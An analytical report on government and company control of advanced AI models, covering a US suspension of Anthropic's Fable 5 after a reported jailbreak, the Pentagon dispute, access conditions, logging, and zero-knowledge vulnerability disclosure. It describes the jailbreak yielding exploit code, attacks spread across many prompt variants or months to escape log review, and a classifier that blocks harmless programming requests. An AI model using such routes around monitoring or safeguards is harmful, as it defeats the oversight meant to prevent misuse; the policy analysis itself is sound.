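Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen the jailbreak find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also thought that no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt every new release. Anthropic did support giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

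Anthropic later tested whether other models could produce the jailbreak's most worrying result, code showing how to exploit one flaw. Every model it tried could, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, also thought the response was out of proportion. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that defenders needed the model and that attackers had others nearly as good.

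Anthropic was right about this jailbreak, judging by the evidence now public. The safeguards might still have failed against a better one, which was what officials had to worry about. But 90 minutes was too little time to find out, and the government could have asked its own testers, who had helped examine Fable's safeguards before the launch.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible.

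On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). About 100 organisations got the model back (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026), all of them American companies or federal agencies. Fable returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the remaining controls.

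In exchange, Anthropic promised to search its models for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company's own list of commitments, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is more specific:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, chosen government agencies will get early access to the model and its safeguards.
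- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and show it reports on misuse before publishing them.
- Anthropic will assign staff to shared research and give government testers computing power.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of this continued earlier work. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it interrupted harmless programming requests more often. Neither list of commitments mentions military use, the subject of Anthropic's older dispute with the government.

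OpenAI also had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready that month. On 26 June it said that, at the US administration's request, it would first offer a preview to partners approved by the government, then release the model more widely in the following weeks. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also describes this as a request. The voluntary scheme wasn't due until August, and OpenAI could in principle have refused. But two weeks before the announcement, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best model off the market.

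### The Pentagon and the two limits

The older dispute began when the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law.

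Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its rules. The recipient already controlled what happened after the handover, and the giver's main leverage was its ability to refuse to sign the next contract.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise the department would either use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions or label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

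The department argued that the armed forces couldn't rely on a supplier that might withdraw its product because of its own views. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in one of the resulting cases, argued that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for elected officials, not a company, to decide how the armed forces operate, and for the department to switch suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. But it is a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

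Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and was arguing instead that it did not "trust" Anthropic. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as both essential to national security and a danger to it.

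The Pentagon said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

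The two courts disagreed about the Constitution as well as the risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

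### What the government needs from the companies

The government depended on Anthropic's products even while treating the company as a threat. It required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after the designation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that on 19 May government lawyers defended the designation in court while other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos to defend against cyberattacks. Needing Claude doesn't seem to have made the Pentagon lenient, and if anything made it less willing to accept the company's limits.

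Agencies that test models are in a weaker position. They need the developer to give them a model before its release, explain how its safeguards work and, under the June commitments, lend them staff and computing power. An agency that wants the next model early has a reason to avoid embarrassing its developer. Officials also relied on Amazon to tell them about the Fable jailbreak, a problem with another company's model, even though government testers had examined the safeguards. The testers may have missed the technique or thought it trivial.

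The public also depends on the companies for some of the results. Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that Fable's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but it included no quotation or figures from CAISI. The researchers may well have thought so, but a regulator's favourable verdict is stronger evidence when the regulator publishes it.

There is little evidence that any of this has softened oversight. The best candidate is the June order. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the draft asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says some industry officials wanted 14. The final order set 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump had withdrawn an earlier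 version over fears that it would make American AI less competitive. The rule did become weaker, but ordinary lobbying and worry about China are enough to explain that, even if no agency has become dependent on a developer.

The end of the June ban is another possible case of capture. Officials had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they accepted a classifier that blocked one known technique. They may have given in because American companies and allies wanted the model back, or they may have learned that their first demand was impossible. The UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers for access, yet its progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable became public, which is weak evidence against capture.

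The evidence would be clearer if an agency delayed a damaging result after accepting a company's computing power, or raised the threshold for a "covered" model just before a favoured company released one. Outsiders would struggle to notice a raised threshold, because the order makes the test behind it classified.

### Public control or political leverage?

The Stimson Center warned in June that governments can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to protect the public. Several facts about the ban suggest that protection was the main aim. The warning that led to the ban came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and other companies called too. Officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal before they imposed controls. They lifted the controls after 18 days, and the published terms concerned security and gave the Pentagon nothing it had wanted. The government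 also limited the release of GPT-5.6, which it would have had no reason to do if it only wanted to punish Anthropic, since OpenAI was on better terms with the president.

Other facts are more consistent with political leverage. The government effectively required a licence from a single company ten days after an order that disclaimed any power to require licences. It acted against Fable but not against other models that could do what Amazon had reported. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer may have contributed to the controls, because officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". If that is true, politics affected a security decision, but the claim rests on that source alone. Sacks denied any connection between the controls and the Pentagon dispute.

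The form of the ban is harder to interpret. It made little sense as protection against a faulty product, because it barred a doctor in London from using Fable but, as written, left it available to any American criminal who knew the jailbreak. But officials had first demanded that Anthropic withdraw the models completely, and export controls may have been the quickest legal tool they had. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground", since Congress never designed those powers for a model that people use over the internet.

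The June ban looks more like a real security scare that officials handled badly than a punishment, although months of hostility probably made them less willing to believe Anthropic. The Pentagon's designation looks much more like leverage. Hegseth announced it in advance as the penalty for refusing a contract term. The government also contradicted itself by treating Anthropic as so dangerous that contractors must avoid it, yet so useful that it might force the company to keep working. The appeals court's ruling means the designation may be legal, but it doesn't resolve that contradiction.

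A sincere decision can still give officials leverage. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that investors would have to consider the risk that the government would switch off the company's models again. The company can take that threat into account the next time officials ask for something, even if they don't repeat it.

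The ban could also make AI companies less open with the government, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a research group, warned. Anthropic had told the government about Fable in advance and let government testers examine the safeguards, but neither step prevented the ban. OpenAI's first response, though, was to let the government approve the first users of GPT-5.6 before releasing the model more widely.

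## Which conditions on a recipient can be enforced?

Anthropic could not enforce its two limits on the Pentagon. A giver can enforce a condition only if it can notice a breach and still has something the recipient wants. An AI company usually meets both requirements with customers who log in to its model, because they have to come back for every answer, but someone who has already learned a secret may never need the giver again.

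### Limits on use

OpenAI lets organisations in its vetted cybersecurity programme use its models only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and only their own staff may use them. Government customers also agree not to use the models for offensive operations. The models enforce some of these conditions by refusing requests that break them, unless a jailbreak bypasses the refusals.

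*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a firmer limit, which is to remove capabilities from the model itself. Training a separate model for each group of users would be ideal but costs too much. The paper's method, GRAM, instead trains one model from which the developer can later remove chosen capabilities, so each user gets a version with only the approved ones. A jailbreak can't unlock an ability that the version doesn't have. Malicious users also found it harder to train a removed ability back in than to restore one that developers had tried to make an ordinary model unlearn. But a professional who writes exploits needs a version that can write them, and no version can identify whose network an exploit is for.

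### Logging and audit

Anthropic generally keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it previously didn't keep. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In one kind of jailbreak, the attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one works. If automated checks flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

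An attacker who spreads the work over several months leaves Anthropic less data to compare, because it normally deletes unflagged data after 30 days. The bigger weakness is that customers dislike being monitored. After they complained, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention while it prepared customer-hosted storage. For internal work, it also lets organisations with such an exemption use every model in its Cyber Verification Program without retention. Some users with the fewest safeguards may therefore also be monitored the least.

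### Withdrawal and expiry

Withdrawal is the easiest condition to enforce because both companies can end a customer's access at their own discretion. If an organisation has more users than its tier allows, Anthropic automatically suspends special access for all the organisation's workspaces until it is back within the limit.

The threat of withdrawing access is weaker once the customer can get a similar model elsewhere, as anyone could after the release of GLM-5.3. The company also has to detect the misuse before it can act, and it may hesitate to cut off a large customer or an investor.

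An expiry date would end access without anyone having to detect anything. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest tier will have to stop using long-lived keys. This limits the damage from a stolen key, but an approved organisation can make a new one. If the approval itself expired, the organisation would have to show again that it qualified. The approval would need to lapse automatically unless somebody renewed it. The deadlines for destroying the last smallpox samples did not take effect automatically, and the World Health Assembly kept postponing them.

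### A duty to report and fix flaws

OpenAI's participation terms require a customer to report suspected misuse of its login details immediately, but not to report or fix the flaws it finds using the model.

Project Glasswing's original agreements included confidentiality terms that could have discouraged reporting. Anthropic added them at members' request, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). In May, Anthropic told members that they could generally share findings at their own discretion. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* adds that they could tell the authorities, the public and the media. The change allows members to warn others but doesn't require them to.

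An AI company could enforce a duty to report software flaws, since its logs show what the model found. It could give customers a week to report each flaw to the software's maker, then check the logs for unreported flaws. This wouldn't work for customers whose data the company doesn't keep.

A duty to fix is harder to apply fairly. The company could rescan open-source code to check whether a flaw remained, but it couldn't rescan a bank's private systems. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also point out, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, that patching every flaw is often unnecessary and would disrupt hospitals and utilities, which have to keep their systems running all day. A sensible rule would let them protect a vulnerable machine in other ways, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

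### A ban on passing it on

OpenAI forbids customers to share or sell their access without its written consent. A customer that breaks this rule must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, and the usual limits on liability don't apply. Government bodies that can't legally accept this term are exempt, so the penalty may not apply to some of the recipients that are hardest to sue.

Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models for clients, but each service needs separate approval. The client can receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, never the model's raw answers.

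Security keys and limits on the number of users make accounts harder to lend, but they can't stop an approved user from typing in an outsider's question and emailing back the answer. A company might notice that a hospital's analyst had started asking about a foreign bank's software, though a careful user could avoid such an obvious change.

### Why a secret is harder to control

Most of these conditions depend on the giver running the model. If the recipient holds a secret instead, the giver has fewer options.

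| Condition | What the giver can do once the recipient knows the secret |
|---|---|
| Limits on use | Rely on a promise, as Britain did with its veto over the atomic bomb |
| Logging and audit | Inspect the places the recipient declares, as the WHO does with smallpox |
| Withdrawal | Nothing directly, though a patch can make a software flaw useless |
| Expiry date | Publish on an agreed date, which ends the recipient's advantage but also informs attackers |
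| Duty to report and fix | Tell the software's maker directly |
| Ban on passing it on | Seek punishment for a leak, if anyone can trace it |

A giver can regain some control by supplying something else that the recipient keeps needing. This is why Britain got a better deal from its uranium ore than from its bomb research. Buyers of exploits use the same method on sellers when they pay in instalments.

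Courts can punish a person or company that passes on a secret, as one did with Peter Williams, but only after the secret has been shared. A foreign government that breaks a promise usually faces no court.

### Several recipients with opposed interests

If a giver can't control one recipient, it could choose several that will watch one another. But each extra recipient is another possible source of a leak. If each independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one of n recipients leaks that year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

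Suppose also that the secret is a software flaw, and that each recipient independently has a 70 per cent chance of reporting it to the maker. These figures are only illustrative.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance that at least one reports the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 70% |
| 3 | 6% | 97% |
| 10 | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 64% | Almost 100% |

The second and third recipients add a lot of protection for a small extra risk. Further recipients mostly add risk. The risk also grows with time, so ten recipients who hold the secret for five years are as likely to leak it as fifty who hold it for one. This reasoning favours a short list when any single recipient can get the danger removed, but it doesn't suit a programme like Glasswing, where each software maker has to repair its own products.

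Real leaks aren't fully independent. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that the security of a restricted model depends on the developer and its contractors as well as on every recipient. If a contractor is the weakest point, cutting the number of recipients from fifty to ten barely helps. Choosing more careful recipients can help more than choosing fewer. Ten recipients that each have a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking are about as safe as one with a 2 per cent chance.

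The recipients' interests also have to conflict over the condition being enforced. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete in cloud computing, and all three joined Glasswing at the start. If one of them hid a flaw in software they all use, another might find and report it. But none of them has much reason to ask Anthropic to admit a smaller competitor. Rival governments may be less likely than companies to report a flaw, since in the game that Moore and colleagues studied, evenly matched states usually both kept the flaw to themselves. At least one recipient should therefore be someone who would suffer if the flaw stayed open, such as a software maker with exposed customers, and who is free to report it without asking the others.

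### Who should choose?

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model can make defence "dependent on a vendor's private allocation decisions". It describes monitored access for verified defenders as more promising.

Published criteria make the vendor's decisions easier to check. Under Anthropic's rules, a small security-testing firm without a recognised credential can qualify for the middle tier if it has been in business for at least a year, employs two certified testers, describes its services publicly and shows evidence of recent work. A rejected firm can see which of these it lacks. But Anthropic doesn't promise to approve every firm that qualifies, so a firm that meets every requirement can't show that its rejection was wrong.

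That firm would need an appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps those who forgot a document. OpenAI offered less to one security researcher, who described the experience in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on its community forum. The identity check succeeded but the application failed. Support staff couldn't explain why, and replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The researcher said that a colleague on the same team had got in after a few attempts, which suggests a technical fault. This is only one case, but an appeal should correct this kind of mistake. A proper appeal would go to someone who hadn't made the first decision and who would give at least a general reason.

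An independent panel could hear appeals and check a sample of approvals and refusals to see whether Anthropic was following its own criteria. It would be too slow to handle every application, since the company aims to decide the simplest ones within two days. Finding members would be difficult, because many of the people with the right expertise work for companies that want access.

A public body has more authority than a company to decide which hospitals or foreign governments should get access first, and it may know about threats that the company can't see. But it answers to its own country, and in June the US government cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations. A public body could reasonably set the criteria, with the company applying them and an independent panel hearing appeals, though foreign applicants would still depend on a government that isn't accountable to them.

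### A federal access programme

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy first proposed a fairly modest role for government. Its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* lets AI developers choose which defenders get access, based on how securely they can use a model and how much others depend on them. The government would test models, fund research and offer guidance and incentives.

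Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, writing for the same institute after Mythos Preview appeared, want the US government to negotiate access itself. A task force that includes the intelligence agencies would identify where access would help most. The White House's budget and cyber offices would then negotiate agreements with AI companies for federal agencies, contractors and other important organisations. The agreements would cover current and future models and deal with how to protect the models and any flaws found in government networks.

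They give good reasons for this. Only the government can repair the software it builds for itself, and Glasswing doesn't cover that software. They also want agreements to include cheaper models, because Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller ones and a small utility could not afford to run it everywhere.

Some objections to restricted access apply to this plan too. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt largely meet the Stimson Center's demand for more effort on defence, because much of their plan is about finding flaws, fixing them and protecting systems that nobody can patch. Anton Leicht's worry about political leverage is harder to answer, because the plan includes no independent panel or appeal to limit that leverage.

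The plan also gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in testing federal networks with AI. If a test finds a flaw in widely used commercial software, the agency may want to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The agreements could require the NSA to report such flaws to the software's maker, and have an inspector from outside the intelligence agencies check that it does.

### Proof without handover

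A giver who only needs to convince people of a danger may not have to give the details to anyone. Google's quantum researchers tried this in 2026. Bitcoin and many other systems rely on elliptic curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break, though nobody has built one yet. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, published on 31 March, Babbush and Neven (2026) estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

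The researchers withheld their circuits, the sequences of operations that made the attack cheaper. They published a zero-knowledge proof instead, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers publish a hash of a secret circuit, so they can't swap it for another one later.
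2. A program uses the circuit's own data to generate about 9,000 random test inputs. This makes it very hard for the researchers to pick easy ones.
3. The program runs the circuit on those inputs, checks the answers and counts the qubits and operations.
4. Other software produces a short proof that the circuit passed. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

The proof covers only the step of the attack that needs the most computing resources. The figure of 500,000 qubits also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof can't confirm.

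In April the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that passed Google's checks. Its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that bugs in the checking program let a circuit use almost six million of the most resource-intensive operations while the program counted none. Google fixed the bugs, and its own results still held. But anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust the software that checks it, which few people can examine.

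The secret lasted about two months. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) published circuits that needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer of the resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, wasn't surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he says his team had already published the key technique in a paper about a different algorithm.

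Gidney thinks such secrets will usually fail. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He says Google's paper led directly to a public challenge to improve the same step, and *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to do so. Violent attackers can also learn from a proof whom to threaten. He now concludes that "we should just publish openly."

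Google's proof worked as a warning because defenders didn't need the circuits. Replacement cryptography already exists, and they only needed a reason to adopt it sooner. A similar proof might help someone like Charlie Miller show a buyer that an exploit works before handing it over, though the buyer still couldn't tell who else had it.

However, a software maker usually has to see a flaw before writing a patch. The method also works only for claims that a computer can check, and no program can confirm that a modified virus spreads between ferrets. Even when a proof is enough to warn people, Trail of Bits argues that it can't replace eventual publication, which gives defenders details they can use and lets other researchers build on the work.
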